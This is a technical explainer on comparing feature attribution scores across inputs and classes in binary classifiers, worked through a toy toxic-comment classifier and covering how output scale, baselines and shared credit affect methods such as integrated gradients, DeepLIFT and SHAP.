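# Comparing attribution scores across inputs and across classes in a binary classifier

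## Attribution scores and the outputs of a binary classifier

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or toxic and harmless comments. Many classifiers are neural networks with so many parameters that nobody can tell from reading them why a particular input ended up in one class. Feature attribution methods address this problem for one input at a time. They give each feature, meaning a part of the input such as a word, a pixel or a table column, an attribution score, which is a signed number for how much that feature pushed a chosen output of the classifier up or down. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys these methods and traces many of the disagreements between them to choices that users rarely see.

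Software usually shows the scores as colours laid over the text or image, often red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it. Readers then compare the colour of a word with that of its neighbour, the same word in another comment, or the same word in the map for the other class. Whether these comparisons support any conclusion depends on the classifier's output layer, which output value the scores were computed for, and the reference input used to compute them.

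### One logit or two

A neural binary classifier usually converts logits, which are raw scores that can take any value, into probabilities between 0 and 1 in one of two ways. Here p1 is the probability of the positive class (toxic, say) and p0 is the probability of the negative class.

| | Single-output classifier | Two-output classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | one logit, z | one logit per class, z1 and z0 |
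| Last step | sigmoid: p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) | softmax: p1 = exp(z1) / (exp(z0) + exp(z1)) |
| Negative class | p0 = 1 − p1 | p0 = exp(z0) / (exp(z0) + exp(z1)) |
| Log-odds, log(p1/p0) | z | z1 − z0 |

The two designs are closer than they look, because a softmax over two classes is a sigmoid of the difference between the logits. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z1) proves it:

p1 = exp(z1) / (exp(z0) + exp(z1))

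= 1 / (1 + exp(−(z1 − z0))) = sigmoid(z1 − z0)

In both designs, the probabilities depend only on the log-odds. Adding 10 to both logits of a two-output classifier changes neither probability. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same fact to correct scores for softmax layers. A single logit in a two-output classifier can therefore change without affecting the prediction, if the other logit changes equally. Part of a feature's score for one logit may reflect this kind of change, and that part is called the shared component.

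### A small classifier of toxic comments

Take a website that runs a classifier over its comments. The classifier responds to three features: an insult, a threat and the word "thanks". Each feature equals 1 if the comment contains it and 0 if not, and the log-odds of toxicity are

log-odds = −2 + 3 × insult + 2 × threat − 1.5 × thanks

The numbers are invented, and a real classifier would be far messier, but a plain sum lets readers check every score by hand. Either architecture can implement it, by setting z or z1 − z0 equal to the sum.

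| Comment | Contains | Log-odds | Probability of toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none of the three | −2 | 0.119 |
| A | insult | 1 | 0.731 |
| B | insult and threat | 3 | 0.953 |
| C | insult and "thanks" | −0.5 | 0.378 |

If the site flags every comment with a probability above 0.5 (log-odds above 0), it flags A and B but not C.

### The target output

An attribution method explains one number at a time. That number is the target output, and a binary classifier offers several candidates. Comment A differs from the empty comment only by its insult, so the whole change in the target output between the two belongs to the insult. The size of that change depends on the candidate (logarithms are natural):

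| Target output | Empty comment | Comment A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p1 | 0.119 | 0.731 | +0.612 |
| Log-probability, log p1 | −2.127 | −0.313 | +1.814 |
| Log-odds, log(p1/p0) | −2 | 1 | +3 |
| Toxic logit alone, z1, in a two-output classifier | any value | any value | any value |

The last row has no numbers because the probabilities determine only the difference z1 − z0, not the individual logits. In a single-output classifier, the only logit is the log-odds, so the probability determines it.

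If a user doesn't choose a target output, the method's convention determines it, and conventions differ between methods. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain a function whose output is between 0 and 1. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, likewise explain the probability of a class. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the layer before the sigmoid or softmax because the probability flattens near 0 and 1 (saturation). *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, a study of how people walk, removes any final softmax before computing scores. Someone who runs two packages with their usual settings on comment A may therefore get 0.6 from one and 3 from the other, with no error in either. This is a good reason for Sarpong and Commey's proposed reporting checklist to include the target output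 in its first item.

### Baselines and completeness

To score the presence of a feature, an attribution method has to represent the feature's absence. It does this with a baseline, which is an input, or a set of inputs, against which it measures the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the baseline by pointing out that people assign blame to a cause by imagining the case without it. They suggest a black image for image networks and an embedding of zeros for text (an embedding is the list of numbers by which a network represents a word). For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues used the background frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the scores over many shuffled copies of the sequence. In the toxic-comment example, the natural baseline is the empty comment.

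Many methods aim at completeness, the property that the scores of an input add up to its target output minus the baseline's target output:

sum of scores = f(input) − f(baseline)

Here f is the target output. When the baseline is a set of inputs, the average of f over the set replaces f(baseline). *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) lists "completeness", "summation to delta" and "efficiency" as names for this property.

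With log-odds as the target output, the insult in comment C scores +3 and "thanks" scores −1.5. These scores sum to 1.5, which is the difference between C's log-odds of −0.5 and the empty comment's −2. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero, because the scores then add up to roughly the output for the input being explained. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) includes a near-zero score in its definition of a baseline. For a binary classifier, this advice depends on whether the output is a probability or log-odds. No baseline is near zero on both scales, because a probability near 0 means strongly negative log-odds, while log-odds of 0 mean a probability of one half.

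Completeness fixes the sum of the attribution scores but not how that sum is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), which rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 3). Their own method credits the whole increase to x1, while a method that averages over the orders in which features can be added gives each feature one half. Both attributions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective". The division can also depend on the baseline. For the product of x1 and x2 at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature one half, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives everything to x2.

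### How seven methods produce scores

Gradient times input requires the least computation of the seven methods. It multiplies a feature's value by the derivative of the target output with respect to that feature, evaluated at the input. The result is complete only when the target output is linear in the features. For the probability of comment A, the insult's score is 3 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.590, slightly less than the true change of 0.612.

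Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces that single derivative with its average along the straight line from the baseline to the input. It then multiplies this average by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and on comment A the method gives exactly 0.612. In practice, computing the average takes 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

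DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network once on the input and once on the baseline, and records the difference in each neuron's activation. It then passes the difference in the target output back through the layers. At each nonlinearity, its "Rescale" rule replaces the slope with the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. Ancona and colleagues found that the result is a good one-step approximation of integrated gradients for most networks, though it loses completeness in networks that multiply activations together, as some recurrent networks do.

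Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP also works backwards. It starts with the target output, divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this down to the input. The total is meant to stay the same at every layer, so that the scores add up to the output itself, with no explicit baseline. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies LRP to text and computes a separate set of scores for each possible class.

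Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. To score a model's features, we add them to the baseline one at a time in random order. A feature's score is the average change in the target output when it is added. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, with the model's average output as the starting point. An exact calculation needs every subset of the features, so most software estimates the values. The name "SHAP" covers several ways of making a feature absent, and *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows that these can give very different results.

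LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of a text with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The model's coefficients are the attribution scores. These scores need not add up to the change in the output, which is one reason Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's weighting as heuristic.

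Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid of responses to some pattern. The method weights each map by the gradient of the class score, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero (*Grad-CAM*, 2016). The output is a heat map of regions that raise the score. It has no completeness property and cannot show evidence against the class.

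Grad-CAM cannot be applied to the toxic-comment classifier because the classifier has no feature maps. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all give +3 for an insult, +2 for a threat and −1.5 for "thanks" when the target output is the log-odds and the baseline is the empty comment. LIME gives the same scores if it fits the log-odds without a penalty on the coefficients.

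LRP agrees only in versions that include the constant −2, which belongs to no feature, when dividing up the output. The form that Ancona and colleagues analyse includes it, and the insult in comment C scores +3. The simplest form in Sarpong and Commey omits it, so the output of −0.5 is divided in proportion to the contributions +3 and −1.5 alone. The insult then scores 3/1.5 × (−0.5) = −1 and appears to count against toxicity.

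### Three comparisons

On real networks the methods agree much less. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A comparison of scores therefore has to use a single method. That leaves three kinds of comparison, and an auditor the website hires after user complaints could plausibly need each of them.

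The simplest comparison is between features of one input. Comment C contains an insult, but the classifier let it through, so the auditor asks how much of the insult's effect "thanks" cancelled. The two scores share an input, a baseline and a target output. In log-odds, the insult scores +3 and "thanks" scores −1.5, so "thanks" cancelled half of the insult's effect. Removing "thanks" would also change the outcome, because C without it is comment A, which the site flags.

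A comparison between inputs compares the scores of two comments. Suppose comments A and B contain the same insult, and the person who wrote A complains of harsher treatment. The auditor needs to know whether the insult counted for more in A than in B. In log-odds, it scores +3 in both. If the auditor's software explains probabilities instead, the two scores can differ even though the classifier adds the same 3 to the log-odds each time.

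The last comparison is between the two classes for one input. The auditor maps comment C once for "toxic" and once for "harmless", and the insult is red on both maps. A single-output classifier cannot produce this pair if each map explains the log-odds of its own class, because the scores for "harmless" are then the scores for "toxic" with the signs reversed. A two-output classifier can produce it when each map explains one logit. For example, the insult may raise the harmless logit by 1 and the toxic logit by 4. The log-odds of "toxic" then rise by 3, so the insult is not evidence that the comment is harmless, even though it is red on the "harmless" map.

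## How the output scale changes scores from one input to the next

In log-odds, the insult gets the same score in comments A and B, so the complaint from A's author doesn't hold. In probabilities, the complaint seems to hold, partly because a complete method's scores add up to a different total for each input.

The empty comment has a probability of 0.119, and no probability exceeds 1, so on the probability scale a comment's scores cannot add up to more than 0.881, however toxic the comment is. In comment A, the insult receives the whole total of 0.612. Comment B also contains a threat, which adds 2 to the log-odds but raises the total probability score only to 0.833. That total is split between the insult and the threat, so the insult scores lower than in comment A. Log-odds have no upper limit. On that scale, the threat raises the total from 3 to 5 and receives a score of 2, while the insult's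 score stays at 3.

### Scores for a saturated output

Shrikumar and colleagues use an extreme case of this to explain why they apply DeepLIFT to the logit. Their classifier outputs the sigmoid of x1 + x2, and the baseline sets both features to 0, which gives a probability of 0.5.

| Input (x1, x2) | Logit | Probability | Score of x1 for the logit | Score of x1 for the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
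| (50, 0) | 50 | almost 1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| (100, 100) | 200 | almost 1 | 100 | 0.25 |

From the first input to the second, x1's contribution to the logit doubles, but its score for the probability halves. The scores for the probability sum to 0.5 for both inputs, and in the second, half of that goes to x2. (The paper's text gives the second output as "very close to 0", evidently a slip for 1, since 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.) Shrikumar and colleagues warn that such scores can mislead when compared across inputs, because a stronger contribution to the logit doesn't always produce a higher score.

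Without x1, the second input still has a logit of 100 and the probability stays at almost 1, so the 0.25 isn't the effect of removing x1 either.

### The slope of the sigmoid

Gradient times input isn't complete, so it has no fixed total to share out, but the probability scale distorts it even more. Write z for the log-odds. The derivative of the sigmoid is

dp/dz = exp(−z) / (1 + exp(−z))² = p(1 − p)

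where the last step uses 1 − p = exp(−z) / (1 + exp(−z)). By the chain rule, for any feature,

gradient of the probability = p(1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds

The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when the probability is one half, and shrinks towards 0 as the probability approaches 0 or 1. All features of one input share the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking or ratios. But it varies a great deal between inputs. It is 0.197 for comment A and 0.045 for comment B, so gradient times input gives the insult a score of 0.590 in A and 0.136 in B. A reader comparing the two maps would conclude that the insult counted more than four times as much in A.

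A classifier with two softmax outputs has the same factor, p(1 − p). *ECSEL* (2026), which proposes a classifier built from explicit equations, derives the sensitivity of a softmax probability to a feature. For each class, this sensitivity is the class's probability times (its logit gradient minus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' logit gradients). With two classes, this reduces to p1 × p0 × (gradient of z1 − gradient of z0), which is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds.

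This shrinkage also occurs outside binary classification. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method for finding which components of a language model produced a prediction, starts from logits partly because the softmax gradient vanishes when the model is very confident of the next word. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a milder form in methods that trace a language model's answers to its training documents. The usual training loss in these methods is the negative log-probability. Its gradient has a factor of 1 − p, which can suppress the signal from words the model already predicts confidently. A loss in log-odds avoids this factor.

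### The same insult in three comments

The comparison is stranger with comment C, which contains both the insult and "thanks". The table gives the insult's score in all three comments, using the empty comment as the baseline.

| Method and target output | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three methods, log-odds | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley values, probability | 0.612 | 0.532 | 0.480 |
| Integrated gradients, probability | 0.612 | 0.500 | 0.517 |
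| Gradient times input, probability | 0.590 | 0.136 | 0.705 |

Each Shapley value averages a feature's effect over the two orders in which the features of B or C can be added. In B, the insult raises the probability by 0.612 if it comes first and by 0.453 (from 0.5 to 0.953) if it comes after the threat, for an average of 0.532. In C, the insult raises the probability by only 0.348 if it comes after "thanks", because "thanks" has already lowered the probability to 0.029, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. So a feature that lowers the probability can shrink the insult's score, as a second toxic feature does.

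Integrated gradients divides the total in proportion to the log-odds contributions, at least in a classifier as simple as this one. In B, the insult gets three fifths of the total of 0.833. In C, the total is 0.258, and the insult gets twice that amount while "thanks" gets its negative. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same figures.

The methods rank the comments differently on the probability scale. Shapley values rank C last, integrated gradients ranks B last, and gradient times input ranks C first because C's probability, 0.378, lies on the steep part of the sigmoid. An auditor who compares comments on this scale could get a different ranking by switching software.

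*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) gives general formulas for Shapley values in a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features. In log-odds, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by its difference from its average. In probabilities, it also depends on the other feature's value and on how widely both features vary in the data.

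The log-odds and probability scales can disagree about which feature matters most, and even about whether a feature counts for or against the class. When both features are at their averages, both log-odds scores are 0, but both probability scores are above 0 if the average input leans towards the positive class. This happens because Kumar and Chandran measure scores from the average output over all the data, and learning a feature's value removes some uncertainty, which by itself moves the expected probability. The toxic-comment classifier can't produce this disagreement over signs with a single baseline such as the empty comment, because its log-odds are a plain sum and the probability always moves in the same direction as they do.

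Plain sums have another advantage for comparing inputs. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) studies naive Bayes, which adds up one log-odds contribution per feature. With two classes and the paper's chosen reference distribution, the Shapley values differ from these contributions only by a shift that is the same for every individual. Subtracting one person's scores from another's cancels the shift, so the difference is the same with either set of scores.

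### Equal evidence, unequal effect

Log-odds scores can also be misread, because equal steps in log-odds can change the probability by very different amounts. A step of 3 from the empty comment's log-odds of −2 raises the probability by 0.61. The same step from comment B's log-odds of 3 would raise it from 0.953 to 0.998, a gain of only 0.045. A map in log-odds would show both steps in the same shade of red, and a user who reads the shade as the change in the probability of toxicity would be badly wrong about one of them.

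The two steps represent equally strong evidence. Adding 3 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of toxicity by exp(3), about 20, whatever the odds were before. Statisticians have long measured evidence by the change in log-odds, and credit scorers still do. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a loan applicant whose estimated risk of default rises from 10% to 20% once the lender sees how much of their available credit they use. The odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the information provides log(2.25) = 0.81 units of evidence. The same amount of evidence would raise another applicant's risk from 80% to 90%, or from 1% to about 2.2%.

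Sudjianto and Burakov define evidence by how often people actually default, and a model's log-odds match it only if the model's odds are correct. The insult's +3 in A and B therefore shows only that the classifier gave it equal weight in both. Testing whether an insult is equally good evidence of toxicity when it appears beside a threat requires labelled comments, because no attribution method can determine this.

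### Which scale for which question

The author of comment A could mean at least three things by "harsher treatment", and each calls for a different number.

| Question about the insult | Number to compare | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the classifier give it the same weight? | its log-odds score | 3 | 3 |
| How much did its presence raise the probability? | the fall in probability when it is removed | 0.612 | 0.453 |
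| Would the site flag the comment without it? | the remaining log-odds, against the threshold of 0 | −2 (no) | 0 (no) |

Probabilities suit the second question and any use in which the probabilities themselves matter. Kumar and Chandran give the example of a bank that uses them to estimate its expected default rate. Even on the probability scale, though, an attribution score answers the second question only indirectly. B's Shapley value of 0.532 averages the insult's effect with and without the threat, but the user's comment contains the threat. Deleting the insult and running the classifier again gives the 0.453 directly.

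The third question involves a decision threshold, so one could explain the decision itself, with an output of 1 if the site flags the comment and 0 if it doesn't. Kumar and Chandran did this for their logistic regression and found that the Shapley values jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical inputs can get very different scores.

The toxic-comment classifier is exactly at such a jump. In comment B, the insult scores 1 and the threat scores 0 because the site flags an insult alone but not a threat alone, which has log-odds of exactly 0. If the classifier's constant were −1.99 instead of −2, the site would also flag a threat alone, and the insult and the threat would score 0.5 each, even though no comment's probability would change by more than 0.0025.

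Log-odds work better near a threshold, because the threshold is a fixed point on the scale and an auditor can compare the scores with the distance to it. In Sudjianto and Burakov's set-up, a lender declines an application when the estimated log-odds of default exceed a cutoff. Sudjianto and Burakov explain a refusal by calculating how far the applicant's log-odds exceed those of people who only just passed, then dividing that difference among the parts of the credit record.

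Probability scores can fail at this task. Suppose the website lowers its threshold to 0.45. It would still flag comment B without the insult, because B's probability would be 0.5. But the insult's Shapley value in probability is 0.532, more than the 0.503 by which B exceeds the threshold, so the scores wrongly suggest that B would not be flagged without it. In log-odds, B is 3.2 above the threshold and the insult accounts for only 3, which correctly implies that B would still be flagged. A real network's log-odds are rarely a plain sum, so this subtraction is at best a guide, and the auditor should still delete the insult and rerun the classifier.

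### What practitioners explain

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) use gradients of the log-probabilities in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, but say that gradients of the logits are more common in explainability research. SHAP users also often work in log-odds, which *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) treats as the standard case for a binary target.

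For classifiers that return only a probability, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) converts each probability to log-odds before estimating Shapley values. Its motivating example is a medical triage note with two warning signs that largely repeat each other. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so scores computed from the probability make that sign look almost irrelevant.

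Converting probabilities to log-odds works only up to a point, because a computer rounds the probability for a logit of 50 to exactly 1, which has infinite log-odds. The method therefore clips probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999. This limits the log-odds to between about −9.2 and 9.2, and the output saturates again beyond that range. Both inputs in Shrikumar and colleagues' example would get log-odds of about 9.2. Reading the logit directly avoids this problem, so it is the better choice when the logit is available.

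Analysts also convert log-odds scores to the probability scale, for readers who think in probabilities. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) rescales scores already computed in log-odds and finds that the order of the features changes in the summary plot, which pools scores from many inputs. This is expected because each input needs its own scaling factor.

A baseline made of several inputs can also cause errors, because converting the average log-odds to a probability doesn't generally give the average probability. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two equally likely log-odds, 0 and 4. Their average is 2, but the average of the two probabilities is 0.741, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

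Putting two classifiers' outputs on the same scale doesn't make their attribution scores comparable. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies several methods to a logistic regression and a neural network, and within each model all methods explain the same output. It compares only rankings between the models, on the grounds that the regression's log-odds and the network's logit are different scales. A logit before a sigmoid is also in log-odds, but the caution is still sound, because one model may be far more confident than the other, and all its scores will then be larger.

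*IG-Lens* (2026) favors probabilities, which is a minority position. It divides a change in a language model's output probability among the model's layers, and includes the softmax in the calculation so that the parts add up exactly to the change. It argues that methods working on logits can't measure what a layer contributed to the probability. This is correct for a user who wants that quantity, but the quantity also depends on everything else in the input.

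### Measured effects of the choice

The three experiments below confirm that the choice of output changes the scores, but they evaluate features or pixels within a single input. None tests whether a feature's scores are comparable between two inputs, so the case for using log-odds in that comparison depends mainly on the arithmetic.

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) ran integrated gradients on a language model's answers to 120 questions, changing only whether the output being explained was the logit, log-probability or probability. The scores of the prompt's words had a rank correlation of 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

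The last figure is the most informative for a binary classifier. At any one point, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability are proportional and rank the features identically. But integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path, and the two outputs weight the points on that path differently, so the rankings can differ. Some of the disagreement may be numerical error, because Nguyen also found that the scores on this model were far from satisfying completeness.

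Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, got better results from explaining class probabilities than from explaining raw logits. Their variant of integrated gradients explains the probability of an image's class by default. They evaluated it with DiffID, a test that alters pixels in order of their attribution scores and measures the classifier's response. Switching to the raw class logit lowered the DiffID result in all nine combinations of dataset and network, by an average of 0.129 from 0.405. The ranking of the methods they compared stayed the same.

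Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to saturated logits with tiny or unstable gradients. This is odd, because the softmax saturates the probability, not the logit. The drop could also occur because the probability depends on the competing classes and a single class logit does not. If so, the result is evidence against using raw class logits but is only weak evidence about log-odds.

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) retrained image classifiers so that a planted pattern, the trigger, makes them predict a chosen class. This gives the test a known right answer, because a good attribution map should highlight the trigger. They measured how much of the trigger the top-scoring pixels covered, and how often the trigger still produced the chosen class after they replaced those pixels with clean ones.

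Across nine methods and three datasets, whether probabilities or logits worked better depended on the type of method. Grad-CAM and a related method tended to do better with probabilities, integrated gradients and its relatives did better with logits, and results for methods based on a single gradient fluctuated. Logits did help both the integrated-gradients and single-gradient methods locate the trigger. The difference in performance between the two outputs narrowed as the number of classes grew, which suggests that the choice could matter more with only two classes, but none of the three datasets is binary.

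## How baselines, repeated features and local sampling change scores between inputs

The insult got the same log-odds score, 3, in comments A, B and C because the classifier is a plain sum, the comments share a baseline, each contains one insult, and the methods calculate the scores exactly. In a real audit, some of these conditions usually fail, and the same insult can then get different scores in two comments even though the classifier gives it the same weight in both.

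### An average as the baseline

SHAP usually measures scores relative to the average output over a sample of inputs. Suppose the auditor uses the website's comments as the sample, and 20% of them contain an insult. An insult adds 3 to the log-odds, so insults add 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to the average. The insult feature therefore scores 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 in a comment that contains an insult and −0.6 in one that doesn't.

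| Feature | Share of comments | Score if present | Score if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 20% | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Threat | 5% | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| "Thanks" | 30% | −1.05 | 0.45 |

Comment A now gets 2.4 for its insult, −0.1 for having no threat and 0.45 for having no "thanks". These add up to 2.75, the difference between A's log-odds of 1 and the average of −1.75.

The insult still scores the same in A and B, and the scores for its presence and absence still differ by 3. But its score now depends on how common insults are. On a site where 90% of comments contain an insult, it would score only 0.3.

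Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, show the same shift in a trained network. One feature in their simulated data adds its value to the outcome, and that value averages 2. Integrated gradients gives the feature an average score of about 2 with a baseline of zeros, and about 0 with a baseline of feature averages. They conclude that differences in baselines cause most of the reported disagreement between attribution methods.

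Their larger simulations come close to testing whether one feature's scores are comparable between inputs. For each feature, they measured how well its scores correlated with its known true effects across 1,000 test inputs. Shapley-based methods correlated strongly, as did integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with average baselines. Zero baselines did worse when the effects were nonlinear and the features weren't centred on zero.

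Correlation ignores constant shifts and rescaling, so this result supports using a feature's score to rank inputs but not interpreting the score's size or sign. The simulations also involved predicting a number instead of a class and had no interactions between features.

### One baseline for all inputs, or one for each

If the classifier is a plain sum, a shared baseline shifts a feature's scores equally in every comment, but baselines that vary with the input shift them by different amounts. Suppose comment A comes from a help forum where 20% of comments contain an insult, comment B comes from a gaming forum where 60% do, and the auditor compares each comment with its forum's average. The insult scores 2.4 in A and 1.2 in B, although the classifier adds 3 for it in both. The scores correctly show how far the insult raises each comment above its forum's average, but A's author asked whether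 the classifier treated the two insults equally.

Baselines built from the input are common in genomics. Shrikumar and colleagues used two DNA baselines, one made of letter frequencies that are the same for every sequence and the other made by shuffling each sequence. The shuffle usually preserves the frequencies of dinucleotides, which are pairs of adjacent letters. The standard algorithm dates from 1985 and preserves these frequencies exactly, according to *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026). The shuffled copies therefore match the original's general composition but lose most of its longer patterns.

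In its *DeepLIFT* documentation, Kundaje Lab recommends a baseline that keeps the properties the user doesn't care about and scrambles the rest. For an image classifier, the lab found that using a blurred copy of the image made the outlines of objects stand out, while a black image gave more confusing scores, possibly because the network also responds to colour.

Their advice also explains why shuffling would fail on the toxic-comment classifier. A shuffled comment contains the same insults, threats and thanks as the original, so its log-odds are identical and all three features score 0.

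The choice of baseline often depends on software and habit. Kundaje Lab notes that one DeepLIFT implementation, DeepExplain, uses a single baseline for all inputs, while SHAP's version can generate a new one for each input. SHAP's *DeepExplainer Genomics Example* uses 100 shuffled copies per sequence. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) uses 10 shuffled copies for DeepLIFT but a baseline of zeros for integrated gradients, so its two sets of scores differ in baseline as well as method. *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), a review of attribution methods in genetics, finds no consensus on how to choose a baseline.

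When each input has its own baseline, its scores add up to the model's output for that input minus the model's output for its baseline. An auditor should therefore report the baseline's output beside each map. If the baseline outputs differ much, recomputing both maps with one shared baseline is the safest remedy.

### Three versions of the Shapley value

Shapley values require a rule for calculating the output when some features are absent. Sundararajan and Najmi compare three such rules:

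- Baseline Shapley gives the absent features their values from one baseline.
- Random-baseline Shapley does this for many baselines drawn from the data and averages the results.
- Conditional Shapley averages the output over only those data points that match the input on the features that are present.

To see the difference, add a fourth feature to the toxic-comment example, which records whether the comment is in capitals. The classifier ignores it, but on this site people write in capitals exactly when they insult someone. For a comment with an insult in capitals, the rules give these log-odds scores:

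| Rule | Insult | Capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley, empty comment | 3 | 0 |
| Random-baseline Shapley | 2.4 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Under the conditional rule, if we know that a comment is in capitals, we also know that it contains an insult. Whichever of the two features is added first gets the whole 2.4, so averaging over both orders gives each feature 1.2. These scores measure how much we can learn about the output from each feature in this population, so they can't show whether the classifier uses capitals.

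The conditional rule also treats rare inputs differently from common ones. If no other data point shares any of an input's feature values, fixing any one feature leaves only that input to average over. The first feature in each order then gets the whole difference from the average output, so averaging over the orders gives all features equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrated this with a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of its ten features. The conditional rule gave nonzero scores to the other seven, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical.

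Random-baseline scores also depend on whether the baselines keep the correlations between features. Suppose two features are always both 0 or both 1, equally often, and the output is their product. The average output is 0.5 over the real data but 0.25 if the software draws each feature independently. The output for an input of (1, 1) is 1, so its scores add up to 0.5 with baselines from the real data and 0.75 with independent draws.

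### Repeated features share the credit

The toxic-comment classifier's output depends only on whether a comment contains an insult, but an attribution map usually scores individual words. Suppose a comment contains "idiot" and "moron". Whichever word is added first raises the log-odds by 3 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5. With six different insults, each would score 0.5.

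DeepLIFT shares credit in the same way. NVIDIA's *Understanding Genome Regulation with Interpretable Deep Learning* illustrates this with two inputs to a unit whose output stops rising once their sum reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, each gets a score of 0.5. This flattening is related to saturation, but it happens inside the network, before the log-odds, so choosing log-odds as the target doesn't prevent it.

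Longer comments have more room for repeated insults, so each insult can look paler even when the total evidence is the same. Adding up the scores of all the insults in each comment solves this, because the sum is 3 however many there are.

Low scores for repeated words could have another cause, so the auditor should test for shared credit by deleting one of the insults. If "idiot" and "moron" share credit, the log-odds stay at 1. If the classifier counts each insult separately, each word scores 3 and the deletion lowers the log-odds from 4 to 1.

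### The simulated DNA experiment

Shrikumar and colleagues ran an experiment that shows credit sharing and another distortion in a trained network. They simulated 200-letter DNA sequences and inserted motifs, short patterns that particular proteins bind to. They used motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences had both kinds of motif, a quarter had only GATA1 motifs, a quarter had only TAL1 motifs, and the rest had neither. A sequence could contain up to three copies of a motif, at random positions.

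The experiment used one network with two convolutional layers, trained to answer three yes-or-no questions: whether a sequence contained both the GATA1 and TAL1 motifs, whether it contained GATA1, and whether it contained TAL1. Every method used the background letter frequencies as its baseline.

For each test sequence, they found the five stretches that best matched each motif. They measured match strength as the log-odds that a stretch came from the motif rather than random background, which is unrelated to the classifier's log-odds. Then they plotted each stretch's total attribution score against its match strength. Each plot combined many sequences, so it shows whether a stronger match in one sequence gets a higher score than a weaker match in another.

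For gradient times input, the scores jumped when the match strength reached about 7 and hardly increased after that. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, showed the same jump when multiplied by the input. With both methods, a weak match just above the jump could score almost as high as a strong one. Scores from integrated gradients and DeepLIFT rose more gradually.

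Shrikumar and colleagues trace the jump to units that output nothing until their input passes a threshold. For example, a unit might output x − 10 when x is above 10, and 0 otherwise. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the slope has changed from 0 to 1, so gradient times input gives x a score of 10.01. DeepLIFT with a baseline of 0 gives it 0.01. Two nearly identical inputs on either side of such a threshold can therefore get very different gradient scores, even when the target output is a logit.

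Two smoother methods, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, also made errors when the task was to detect whether both motifs were present. They sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less, even in sequences that contained both motifs. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately, corrected this when used in the network's last layer.

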